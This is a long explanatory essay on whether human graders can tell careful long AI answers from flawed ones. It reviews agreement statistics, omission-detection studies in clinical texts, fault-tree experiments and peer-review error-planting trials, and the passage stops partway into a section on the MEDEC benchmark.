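# Can Human Graders Tell a Careful Long AI Answer from One That Only Resembles It?

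## What grader sensitivity is, and why agreement does not measure it

Companies and researchers pay people to grade long AI outputs such as research reports, clinical notes and essays. The grades help train new models and rank existing ones, and both uses depend on better texts getting better grades. Grader sensitivity is how well a grader's judgments separate better texts from worse ones.

An AI might write a 2,000-word report recommending that a school district ban phones, with one paragraph on the strongest counter-evidence, a large trial in which a ban changed nothing. If someone deletes that paragraph and smooths the transition, the report still reads well, cites its sources and recommends the ban, but it is worse because anyone who relies on it will be surer than the evidence allows. To score the two versions differently, a grader has to read the whole text, know or work out that contrary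 evidence exists, notice that the report never discusses it, decide that the omission matters, and change the score accordingly. If the grader fails at any of these steps, both versions get the same score.

Graders may not even read everything they grade. In *Pander Score* (2026), a paper on chatbots that defer too readily to their users' beliefs, the median grader spent 49 seconds on items that take about 82 seconds to read.

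### Where the grades go

In preference training, graders see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model that predicts which answer a grader would choose, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If graders do not notice when an answer leaves out counter-evidence, the labels carry no penalty for the omission.

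Companies also hire experts to compare AI work with human work. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked people from 44 occupations to rank unlabeled pieces of work, some by models and one by a human professional, on 220 tasks. A comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for that newer model. As models catch up with professionals, graders spend less time rejecting obviously poor work and more time choosing between two pieces that both look competent, where a lack of sensitivity does more damage.

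Researchers also use human grades to validate machine judges, which are language models that grade texts in place of people. They commonly check how often a machine judge's grades match human ones. A machine judge that misses whatever the human graders miss will pass that check.

### Sensitivity and strictness

The deleted paragraph in the phone-ban report is an omission, which is content that a good answer needs and the text lacks. An inserted error is content that someone has added or altered so that the text is now wrong, for example by changing a trial that found no effect into one that found a large effect. A grader can doubt an inserted error and look it up, but an omission leaves nothing to look up, so the grader has to supply the missing point from memory, the source documents or a checklist. The original is the intact version, and the damaged copy is the edited version. The two form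 a test pair, provided that the tester knows before grading which one is better.

Strictness is a grader's general readiness to mark texts down, whether or not they have flaws. It is easy to mistake for sensitivity. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians judged the same 50 AI answers; one passed 52% of them and the other 70%. We can't tell from the pass rates whether the stricter clinician caught bad answers that the other missed or failed more good ones. In *BAIT* (2026), two trained readers searched news articles for passages likely to bias a reader. One marked negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11, a similar gap, which the researchers attributed to a difference in threshold.

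A grader who flags every report will catch every flaw, but their flags won't distinguish flawed reports from sound ones. Any measure of sensitivity therefore has to include both the share of edited texts a grader flags and the share of intact texts they flag. The statistic d-prime combines the two.

Sensitivity also depends on the format of the task. To notice what is missing, a grader who sees only the edited phone-ban report must already know about the trial or suspect that something like it exists. A grader who sees both versions side by side can find the extra paragraph by looking, and need only decide whether it improves the report. Sensitivity in one format therefore does not guarantee sensitivity in the other. *Frankentext* (2025), a study of long machine-written stories, used both formats and reports agreement separately for each. Comparison helps less when the two texts come from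 different systems, because they then differ in nearly every sentence and an omission no longer stands out.

Judging quality is different from guessing whether a machine wrote the text, though graders may do both at once. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but didn't change the style of the work, and they acknowledge that experts may have recognized some of it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert who marks work down because a machine wrote it is grading the author rather than the work. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines this attribution bias in judgments of literary style. Being able to spot machine prose doesn't help a grader with the phone-ban pair, because a machine wrote both versions.

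### Perfect agreement, no sensitivity

Agreement is how often graders give the same judgment. It is popular partly because it needs no answer key: two people grade the same texts and someone counts the matches. Since people sometimes match by luck, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed share of matches and P_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

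Suppose three graders compare four pairs of reports. In each pair, one version contains the counter-evidence and the other lacks it. In pairs 2 and 3, the weaker version is longer because it has extra background. All three graders choose the longer version in every pair.

| Pair | Has the counter-evidence | Longer | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
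| 2 | B | A | A | A | A |
| 3 | A | B | B | B | B |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | B |

The graders agree on every pair. Each chose A twice and B twice, so chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1. Their paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which they preferred the better version, is two out of four, the score expected from random guessing. Adding a hundred more graders like these would change neither number. Real graders are less crude, but length affects their grades too. These three would get the phone-ban pair right because deleting a paragraph makes a report shorter, so a test made only of plain deletions would make them look sensitive to content when they are not.

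A little algebra gives the general case. Let each grader pick the better version with probability p, and let their mistakes be independent. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

The agreement rate A is the same whether graders are right with probability p or 1 − p. Graders who are right 82% of the time agree on about 71% of pairs, and so do graders who are wrong 82% of the time. If graders share a habit, their mistakes are no longer independent, and A can reach 1 while p stays at 0.5, as in the table.

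The 71% is close to a real figure. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each GDPval judgment as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as the average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, where H₁ and H₂ are the scores from two experts who graded the same work, and found 70.8%. Experts who are right about 82% of the time would produce roughly that figure if there were no ties, one piece of work in every pair really were better, and the experts erred independently and equally often. The grades alone cannot confirm the 82% or these assumptions.

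Agreement was also highest for the weakest models. The researchers attribute this to weak work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. That is plausible, but some of the effect may come from how rarely weak models win. GPT-4o's work beat the human's in 12.5% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who never opened the files and each picked the model's work at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of pairs.

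*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, draws on an older distinction between reliability, which is whether graders apply a scheme consistently, and validity, which is whether they measure what they are supposed to measure. Agreement is evidence only of reliability. James also notes that tight deadlines push people towards superficial judgments, which can inflate agreement, and this is a particular worry with long texts. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a machine judge took over the grading of GDPval tasks, and a consistency check found that three models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of pairs. That agreement does not show that the models judged correctly, because they can share a blind spot as easily as people can.

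### What DEER's figures can bear

*DEER* is a benchmark for "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports from what they find. To check its machine judges, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two experts in the relevant field grade each of 45 reports for overall quality from 1 to 5. Grading a report took an hour and a half on average. The two experts' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 and a rank correlation of 0.74. The experts agreed on which of two reports on the same task was better, or that the two were equal, for 79% of pairs.

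Those numbers are respectable for a single overall score on expert-level material, and it is unlikely that the experts scored at random or by entirely private standards. The numbers may be imprecise, though, because each task had only three reports, and at least the correlations with machine judges are averages over these small sets.

The larger difficulty is that the reports came from five different systems, so they could vary in content, structure, sourcing and length all at once. Two experts would agree closely if they both noticed a missing counter-argument, but also if they both liked the tidier layout. To tell these apart, someone would have to remove the counter-argument from a report and see whether the score changed.

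A smaller exercise in the same work comes closer to such a test. Two people checked whether cited sources supported 100 claims drawn from reports, and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. But the final labels comprised 82 supported claims and only 5 unsupported ones, so the kappa is very weak evidence of how well the checkers catch unsupported claims. Han and colleagues saw that this imbalance was a problem for testing their automatic checker, so they made false claims by negating true ones or changing the numbers in them. The configuration they chose was 88.5% accurate on the altered set. Human reviewers read the altered claims only to confirm that they were false. Giving those claims to the two human checkers without telling them about the alterations would have measured human sensitivity to inserted errors.

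### Low agreement is ambiguous too

Low agreement also does not rule out sensitivity, because the statistic can be low even when graders usually agree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of expert scientists judged whether individual points in human-written peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the points, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.12. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 83%. The experts evidently gave most points the same label, which left little room to do better than chance.

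Something similar probably happened in *Play Favorites* (2025), where trained graders had an average Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic related to kappa) of 0.28 but matched a more experienced team's labels 91% of the time on a set of 210 items. The 91% figure is closer to a measure of sensitivity because it compares graders with a standard outside the group. But that standard is still other people's opinions, and with labels this lopsided, a grader could score well by always giving the most common answer.

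In other cases, graders have real reasons to disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental health experts had poor reliability on every factor they scored, and the worst on boundaries and ethical disclaimers. Their disagreements were systematic and reflected different views of what an AI should take on. Each expert might notice every relevant change in an answer and still give it a grade that the other two would reject.

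### What published evaluations leave out

Most papers don't describe their graders well enough for a reader to judge these things. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long-form generated text. They looked for 20 items that a reader would need to understand or repeat each evaluation. The median paper reported 7, and none reported all 20.

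Nearly all the papers (98%) named the qualities graders were to judge, and 85% gave the number of texts. Only about half included the instructions to graders, 29% mentioned pay, and 9% gave a standard error, confidence interval or similar statistic. No paper used a power analysis, the usual calculation of how many texts a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Among papers that stated the number of graders, three was the most common. Mei and colleagues counted generously, giving credit for any information on an item, however little.

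Forty-six percent of the papers reported how well their graders agreed. Mei and colleagues do not consider agreement alone sufficient evidence of a good evaluation, partly because graders can disagree through real differences of opinion as well as through faults such as unclear instructions. Their list of 20 items has no separate item for whether anyone tested the graders on texts of known quality. The closest items are steps to filter out bad data, such as attention checks, reported by 6% of papers, and procedures to ensure the quality of the grading, reported by 22%. Those procedures were usually training periods, pilot studies and other ways of making graders more consistent with one another.

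## What readers notice when material has been deleted

Medical researchers have counted how often readers notice missing content. Doctors already review AI drafts as part of their work, and a missing line in a clinical note can hurt a patient. Omissions are also the most common fault in AI-written notes, making up 54% to 86% of the errors people found in three audits cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

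So people can find omissions when that is their job. But an audit includes only the omissions its auditors noticed, so it can't show how many they missed. Measuring that requires a list of the missing material that doesn't depend on the readers being tested. Three studies had such a list, and the readers in each had something different to check the text against.

### A reply and the patient's message

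In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts were seriously flawed, and the researchers checked whether each physician's edits fixed the problem.

Two of the drafts contained factual errors. One misnamed a medication, and the other gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The errors in the remaining two are closer to omissions, because each draft lacked an urgent warning that the patient needed. One patient had signs of a blood clot. The other was a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses instead.

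At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the flaw in each of the four flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study for clinicians. On average, they missed two thirds of these drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that five of the 20 flagged the reply about the child.

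Those figures are enough to estimate closely how often the physicians caught each type of flaw. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each flaw, so at most 7 caught it. For the average to be two thirds missed, 7 or very nearly 7 must have caught the flaw in each of the three drafts other than the child's. That makes about 14 catches in 40 chances for the factual errors (35%) and about 12 in 40 for the omissions (30%). Fox and colleagues also describe the two rates as roughly equal, at about a quarter to a third each.

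With 20 physicians and two drafts of each kind, a five-point difference can't be distinguished from chance, and a much larger one could have gone undetected. For 5 catches out of 20, the 95% confidence interval is 11% to 47%.

Carelessness explains some of the misses, since between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. But at least 65% missed each flaw, so at least a fifth of the physicians paid enough attention to improve the draft with edits and still missed the flaw.

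Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts made the physicians less watchful. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no serious problems, and in a survey afterwards 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance. People who grade a strong model's reports are in a similar position, because most of what they read is fine.

Measuring sensitivity would require comparing these catch rates with the changes physicians made to the 14 sound drafts, because a physician who rewrote every draft from scratch would have fixed all four flaws without noticing any of them.

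### A summary and its source

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians much more to check against by showing them the full source beside each summary. CARE is a system that flags likely omissions and unsupported statements in AI-written medical summaries. To test it, three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 summaries, which were either notes on a doctor-patient conversation or accounts of a hospital stay based on the patient's records. The clinicians highlighted every source sentence that they considered important and missing from the summary, then edited the summary.

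In 38 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random, the clinicians saw no flags, so these reviews measure how well people detect omissions unaided. The AI had made the omissions itself, since nobody had deleted anything from the summaries. To make the answer key, GPT-5 used a human-written summary as a guide to which source sentences belonged in a good summary, and counted those that the AI's summary didn't cover as omissions.

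Without help, the three clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions (95% interval 41% to 60%). Their individual rates were 70%, 63% and 20%, so none was close to the average.

By a rough estimate, the clinicians' 50% is only modestly better than chance, because they highlighted so much of the source. They highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of those were omissions by GPT-5's key. Sources averaged 52 sentences for the conversations and 115 for the hospital records, or about 92 for the mix of documents in the unaided reviews. The clinicians therefore highlighted roughly 36% of the source, and someone who highlighted that many sentences at random would have caught about 36% of the omissions. The estimate is rough because the documents in the study may have been longer or shorter than average.

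Part of the problem may be the key, which is based on a single reference summary. A clinician with a different but reasonable idea of what matters would highlight many sentences that aren't in the key. Bedi and colleagues did check the key against human judgment. Two clinicians labeled every source sentence in 31 documents of the same two types for whether it was important and whether the summary covered it. The researchers compared the resulting lists of omissions using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when one list includes most of the other and adds little to it. The clinicians' lists matched GPT-5's with an F1 of 0.80 on hospital records and 0.66 on conversations, and matched each other's with an F1 of 0.85 and 0.72.

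The unaided reviewers found 50% of the omissions, and 15% of the omissions they reported were correct, which gives an F1 of about 0.23. The documents were not all the same and the comparison is loose, but the gap is very large. Clinicians seem to come much closer to the key when they ask two narrow questions about each sentence of the source in turn than when they read through it looking for what is missing.

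In the other 37 reviews, CARE flagged source sentences that were probably missing. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% of the omissions in these reviews, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Their highlights and CARE's flags together covered 79%. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without the flags.

The flags made no visible difference to the finished summaries, though. Editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without the flags, according to GPT-5's relabeling of 70 edited summaries. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and relied on the flags less.

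### A report and its own conclusion

Some omissions are visible in the text. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese hospital reports that have a findings section, where the radiologist describes the scan, and an impression, which sums up what the findings mean. Clinical experts planted errors in some reports. Twelve radiologists then read 100 reports, half of them error-free and half containing 64 errors in total, 12 of them omissions.

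In one of the paper's examples of an omission, the findings describe thickened sinus linings with fluid, but the impression reads "Normal study". In another, the word "no" is missing from "no fracture". The second is an omission only in that a word was deleted. The deletion makes the report false, so a reader who compares it with the rest of the report can treat it like any other error. Neither example requires the reader to think of something that appears nowhere on the page.

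Each radiologist caught between 5 and 11 of the 12 omissions, or 42% to 92%. (The paper's abstract gives one resident's rate as 25%, but the detailed results list 5 of 12.) Together, the twelve radiologists caught 89 of a possible 144, or 62%. The rate rose with experience, from 44% for the four residents to 67% for the four attending radiologists and 75% for the four senior radiologists.

These catch rates are easier to interpret than those from the other two studies because the radiologists raised only 2 to 8 false alarms per 100 reports.

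They also didn't all catch the same errors. Two attending radiologists each found about two thirds of the 64 errors, but their agreement on which ones was barely above chance (kappa 0.02), so together they would have found many more than either did alone.

The share of omissions that readers caught rises across the three studies as the comparison gets easier.

| Study | What was missing | What readers could check against | Share caught |
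|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | An urgent warning in a reply | The patient's message and their own knowledge | About 30% |
| Bedi and colleagues | Important points in a summary | The full source | 50% |
| Shen and colleagues | A word or finding in a radiology report | The rest of the same report | 62% |

The trend is consistent with readers needing something to compare a text with, but it can't establish that they do. The radiologists were looking for errors in a set of reports where half contained them, while Biro's physicians were working through an inbox. That alone could explain much of the difference.

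### Does an absence give the reader nothing to point at?

Fox and colleagues found that machine judges were far better at detecting added or altered content than omissions. They suggest this is because an omission leaves no text to point at. If the same thing limits people, readers should catch fewer omissions than factual errors.

Biro's physicians didn't show that pattern, and Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness is specific to machine judges rather than common to all reviewers. They call the comparison only indicative because Biro's task and texts differed from theirs. Shen's results suggest the same conclusion, since the radiologists caught 62% of both omissions and insertions (wrong words added or substituted).

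Both results are weaker evidence against the explanation than they seem, because in each study a careful reader could find two pieces of text that conflicted. In one, the advice about stomach viruses didn't fit the child's symptoms, which were in the message the physician had just read. In the other, the sinus findings were a few lines above the words "Normal study". The explanation predicts that readers will have trouble when there is no such conflict, and neither study included a clear case of that.

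Inattention could also have hidden a real difference in how well physicians recognize errors and omissions. To catch a flaw, a reader has to examine the text critically and then recognize the problem. Suppose physicians examine 40% of drafts critically, and in those drafts recognize 90% of factual errors but only 60% of omissions. Overall, they will catch 36% of the errors and 24% of the omissions. The difference in recognition is 30 points, but the difference in catch rates is only 12, and a study with 40 chances to catch each kind of flaw could easily miss it.

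In Biro's study, at least 13 of 20 physicians left a wrong medication name in the draft, which shows that readers can miss an error even when it is visible. Making graders more sensitive to omissions therefore means addressing ordinary inattention as well as the added difficulty of noticing what is missing.

### When nothing on the page gives the gap away

In older studies, researchers removed material without leaving a contradiction in what remained. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, sorted into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), an experiment first published in 1978, used a tree of reasons why a car won't start. Its seven main branches included ignition faults, fuel problems, vandalism and a catch-all for "all other problems". Participants, including car mechanics, estimated how many of 100 imagined cases of a car not starting belonged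 to each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw a version missing three of the main branches.

Removing a branch doesn't stop cars from failing for that reason, so the missing cases ought to move to "all other problems". For example, if people with the full tree put 40 cases in the three deleted branches and 10 in the catch-all, people with the shorter tree should put 50 in the catch-all. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were largely insensitive to what the tree left out. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) describes the same effect, in which people don't move all of a pruned branch's probability to the catch-all.

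The catch-all branch in effect prompted these participants to estimate how much the diagram left out, and their estimates were still too low. Graders usually get no such prompt, for example when they give a report an overall score from 1 to 5.

Estimating the causes of car trouble is a different task from grading an essay, so the effect may not be the same size for graders. Its possible causes are more useful. Russo and Kolzow set out to test three, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how credible the cover story for the tree was, and separately watched people come up with causes of a fault, to isolate the role of availability.

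Each of the three has a counterpart in grading. If the phone-ban report is missing its paragraph on the contrary trial, one grader might not notice the gap because it never occurs to them that such a trial might exist. That would be a failure of availability. Another might know about the trial but assume that a general remark elsewhere, such as "results vary between schools", already covers it. This resembles ambiguity, where it's unclear what falls under the remaining headings. A third might assume that a report this thorough would have mentioned any trial worth mentioning, and so take its credibility as evidence of completeness.

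The three graders would give the same score, but they need different help. A list of important studies would help the grader who couldn't think of the trial. It would do less for the one who believed the general remark was sufficient, because that grader misjudged what counts as covering a point. A more polished report would give the third grader more reason to trust it.

A general remark of this kind is a surviving trace, a mention of the deleted point elsewhere in the text. Traces are common. When Fox and colleagues mapped the facts in a set of clinical notes, 32% of the facts present appeared in more than one place. A trace can expose a deletion, as it did when the sinus findings contradicted the impression, but it can also conceal one. If the phone-ban report has lost its paragraph on the trial but its conclusion still mentions "one null result", a grader may wonder where the discussion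 went, or may feel reassured that the evidence was considered. None of the published figures Fox and colleagues could find on human detection in clinical text covers cases where a full restatement of the missing fact survives.

### Deciding whether the gap matters

A reader who notices that something is missing has to decide whether it should have been there, because every summary leaves things out on purpose. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 53 clinician-written consultation notes with transcripts of the consultations. The model flagged 310 missing facts, about six per note, as material, meaning they could change how someone understood or managed the patient's condition. The model's standard was strict and the notes were brief by design, so many of those facts may have been fair to leave out. Either way, doctors who are used to notes like these have little reason to be alarmed by a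 gap.

Doctors also disagree about which gaps are serious. *OmitEHR* (2026) studies a system that searches patient records for important information missing from AI-written hospital summaries. Two board-certified clinicians independently reviewed the system's ten top-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries. The system had already named the missing items, so the clinicians only had to judge whether each was a clinically meaningful omission.

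At least one clinician thought the omission mattered in 141 of the 250 candidates, but both did in only 71, so when one accepted a candidate, the other agreed about half the time. The clinicians also reviewed 250 candidates from a comparison system based on a general-purpose language model. At least one clinician accepted 83, and both accepted only 17.

Fox and colleagues cite a similar result from another study, in which ten clinicians assessed whether an automated judge's flags on medical notes were genuine. The clinicians' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24.

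A written definition of importance may narrow these differences. Fox and colleagues wrote a rubric with three grades, the most serious for errors that would plausibly change what a clinician does or put the patient at risk. An independent clinician used it to grade 12 errors without seeing the existing grades. The two sets of grades matched on 9 errors and were one grade apart on the other 3. The sample was small and not all the errors were omissions, but the result does show that two parties can apply the same standard to the same error.

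This makes every detection rate above harder to interpret. If GPT-5 labels a sentence as an omission and a clinician doesn't highlight it, the clinician may have missed it or may have seen it and thought it trivial. Only the first is a failure of sensitivity, because more careful reading wouldn't change the clinician's opinion. This is less of a problem in Biro's cases, since hardly any physician would defend leaving out a warning about diabetic ketoacidosis. A deletion tests a grader only if experts agree beforehand that it makes the text worse.

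### From short clinical texts to long reports

The human figures that Fox and colleagues gathered range from about 25% to 92%, depending on the task and what the reader had available. Of the studies behind these figures, only the three in the table measured omissions. None of the three deleted a point from a long AI report and compared graders' scores for the intact and edited versions. Fox and colleagues built hundreds of pairs by deletion, but they tested only machine judges on them.

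The texts were also short. The replies to patients were ordinary messages. The summaries that Bedi's clinicians reviewed averaged about 29 sentences for conversations and 17 for hospital stays, estimated from the length of the sources and how much the AI condensed them. The radiologists needed only two or three minutes per report. By comparison, a 2,000-word report on phone bans has perhaps 100 sentences, and its argument may depend on points that are pages apart.

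Length probably makes omissions harder to detect, because a reader of a long report has more to remember when checking whether a point has come up, and more temptation to skim. Graders may also differ in alertness. Biro's physicians were dealing with messages and had no instruction to look for faults. A professional who spends an hour comparing two reports, as the GDPval experts did, may well be more alert. The graders in *Pander Score*, who spent less time on each item than it takes to read it, may be less so. Biro's 30% therefore can't be taken as a floor or a ceiling for graders in general.

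The lack of a source document is a more serious obstacle. Bedi's clinicians could in principle have found every omission by checking each sentence of the source against the summary. Most research reports have no such source. The relevant evidence is scattered across a literature that the grader may know only in part, so the deleted trial is more like a missing branch of the fault tree than a missing line from a patient's record. Other things being equal, graders should find fewer omissions of this kind than the clinicians did, though none of these studies tested that.

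Graders also respond differently from the participants in these studies. The physicians edited, the clinicians highlighted and the radiologists reported errors. A grader gives a score or picks the better of two texts, and may do so without being able to name a fault. Someone who reads the shortened phone-ban report might find it a little one-sided and give it a 3 instead of a 4, without realizing that a trial is missing. All three studies would have recorded this reader as missing the omission, but the lower score is what matters for training or ranking a model.

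## What readers notice when errors have been inserted

Since the 1990s, researchers at several medical journals have tested peer reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers found. Peer reviewers are researchers who look for faults in a paper and advise the editor whether to publish it. Their task is close to grading a long AI report, because one expert reads thousands of words, usually without a better version for comparison, and gives an overall verdict.

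### Peer reviewers

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues invented a trial of a migraine drug, wrote a manuscript about it with 10 major and 13 minor errors, and sent the manuscript to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 reviewers who replied found about a third of the major errors, and 68 percent of them didn't realize that the paper's results didn't support its conclusions.

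Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that the BMJ was about to publish and inserted eight weaknesses. Of the 420 reviewers they approached, 221 sent reports, commenting on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, a BMJ editorial, reports that no reviewer in the study found more than five and 16% found none. One group received the paper as an ordinary submission and the others knew they were in a study, but the number of weaknesses found did not differ significantly between groups.

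The largest experiment also took place at the BMJ. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) altered three published trial reports so that each contained nine major and five minor errors. They chose reports about ways of organizing clinical work because the subject applies to every medical specialty. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, and between 418 and 522 reviewed each report.

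| Experiment | Manuscript | Errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | Fictitious drug trial | 10 major, 13 minor | About a third of the major errors |
| Godlee and colleagues | Paper accepted by the BMJ | 8 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues | Three published trial reports | 9 major, 5 minor in each | About 3 major, 1 minor |

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33% of those inserted. Reviewers found fewer of the minor errors, on average between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five, according to Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on journal quality.

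These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed because, as Schroter and colleagues point out, a reviewer who has found enough to condemn a paper may stop looking. But many reviewers did not recommend rejecting the first paper, even though it had nine major errors. Seventy percent of those who stayed in the trial recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who dropped out after reviewing it.

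Reviewers who rejected a paper had usually found more of its errors. In Baxt's experiment, they found 39% of the major errors, compared with 30% for those who asked for revisions and 17% for those who recommended acceptance. Noticing errors presumably led some reviewers to reject, but a naturally harsh reviewer will also list more faults. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, because no reviewer saw a version without the inserted errors and nobody measured false alarms.

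Reviewers can also change their recommendations without finding more or fewer errors. In Godlee and colleagues' experiment, hiding the authors' names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, though the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.3 to 1.0). It made no difference to the number of weaknesses that reviewers found. Judged by their recommendations alone, the reviewers who saw the names would have seemed more perceptive.

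### What training changed

Schroter and colleagues used their three papers to test whether training helps. After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, a second received the same material to study at home, and a third received no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months later and the third paper about six months after that.

| Major errors found, out of 9 | Second paper | Third paper |
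|---|---|---|
| Home study | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did. On the third, the gap was between half and two thirds of an error, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier performance and multiple comparisons. Even the trained reviewers missed most of the errors. Four fifths of the workshop participants who gave an opinion had expected their reviews to improve, so graders' confidence in their training is poor evidence that it worked.

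Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers* (2023) reviews 10 trials, only one of which measured error detection. Reviewers in that trial found 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without. Cochrane rates the evidence for this slight improvement as low-certainty. The figures closely match those in Schroter's third paper, which also had 418 reviewers.

The effect on verdicts lasted longer. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. On the third, the figures were 91% and 74%. Rejection was the right recommendation for papers this poor, so the training improved decisions in the trial. But the trial included no sound paper, so the trained reviewers may simply have become stricter.

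### The illusion of knowing

Peer reviewers may miss an error because they are busy or lack specialist knowledge. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) studied errors that readers could catch without specialist knowledge. They asked 94 psychology students to read three short texts at their own pace and look for contradictions. The students first worked through a practice text in which an experimenter pointed out two examples.

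Each student read three texts. One was sound, and each of the other two ended with two sentences that contradicted each other. In a text about politics, for example, a sentence about how voters kept switching parties and candidates came just before an explanation for "this stability". The students wrote down the numbers of any contradictory sentences, explained the contradiction, and rated their understanding of the text from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an illusion of knowing whenever a student missed the contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4.

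They varied how much the students read and how the final sentence was worded. Half the students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, while the other half read two introductory paragraphs first. In one wording, a phrase such as "this stability" presented the claim as something the reader already knew. The other wording presented the stability as a new conclusion: confusion keeps people out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions".

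| Wording of the contradictory claim | One paragraph: missed | Three paragraphs: missed |
|---|---|---|
| As something already known | 11% | 36% |
| As something new | 32% | 62% |

In the hardest condition, 29 of 47 students missed a contradiction between neighboring sentences while looking for one. Twenty-four of the 47 (51%) missed it and reported understanding the text well.

The two extra paragraphs of ordinary introduction made students worse at detecting contradictions, not just more reluctant to report them. In the sound texts, 15% of students who read one paragraph and 19% of those who read three wrongly reported a contradiction in the last two sentences. Students who read three paragraphs caught fewer real contradictions, while false alarms stayed about the same, so their sensitivity (d-prime) fell by half, from roughly 1.8 to 0.9.

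The students' confidence was only weakly related to whether they had caught the contradiction. They rated their confidence 3 or 4 in 68% of the cases where they missed it and in 80% of the cases where they found it. A grader who reports understanding a long answer may therefore have missed a serious flaw in it.

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand a text until something interrupts them. A reader who comes to the words "this stability" looks back for the stability in question and can't find it. When a claim looks new, the reader has no reason to look back and adds it to what came before. If this is right, an error in an AI report will be harder to catch when it is presented as a new finding than when it is worded as a reference to something the reader has just read.

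Some readers also repair a text without realizing it. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992), Otero and Kintsch gave people brief paragraphs containing contradictory statements and later tested their recall. Many who had missed a contradiction remembered only one of the two statements, or neither, while others explained the contradiction away. Otero and Kintsch attribute this to readers believing too strongly in their overall interpretation of the text or in what they already thought. A grader who has decided that a report is careful could do the same.

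Glenberg and colleagues also ran two unpublished studies with a 1,600-word text, much closer to the length of an AI report. A sentence near the end contradicted something readers could infer from earlier passages. In the first study, 92% of the 24 readers were fairly or very certain that they understood the passage with the contradiction. In the second, 95% were confident, and none mentioned the contradiction when the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Unlike the 94 students, these readers were not told to look for contradictions. Many were also unsure that they had understood the earlier passages, and readers who had not understood those would have been unlikely to spot the contradiction.

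### Altered clinical notes

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether doctors could find errors that require specialist knowledge. Its dataset contains 3,848 clinical texts for testing whether language models can check medical notes. Each text is either correct or contains one error, in the diagnosis, the cause of an infection, the treatment, the choice of drug or the next step in the patient's care.

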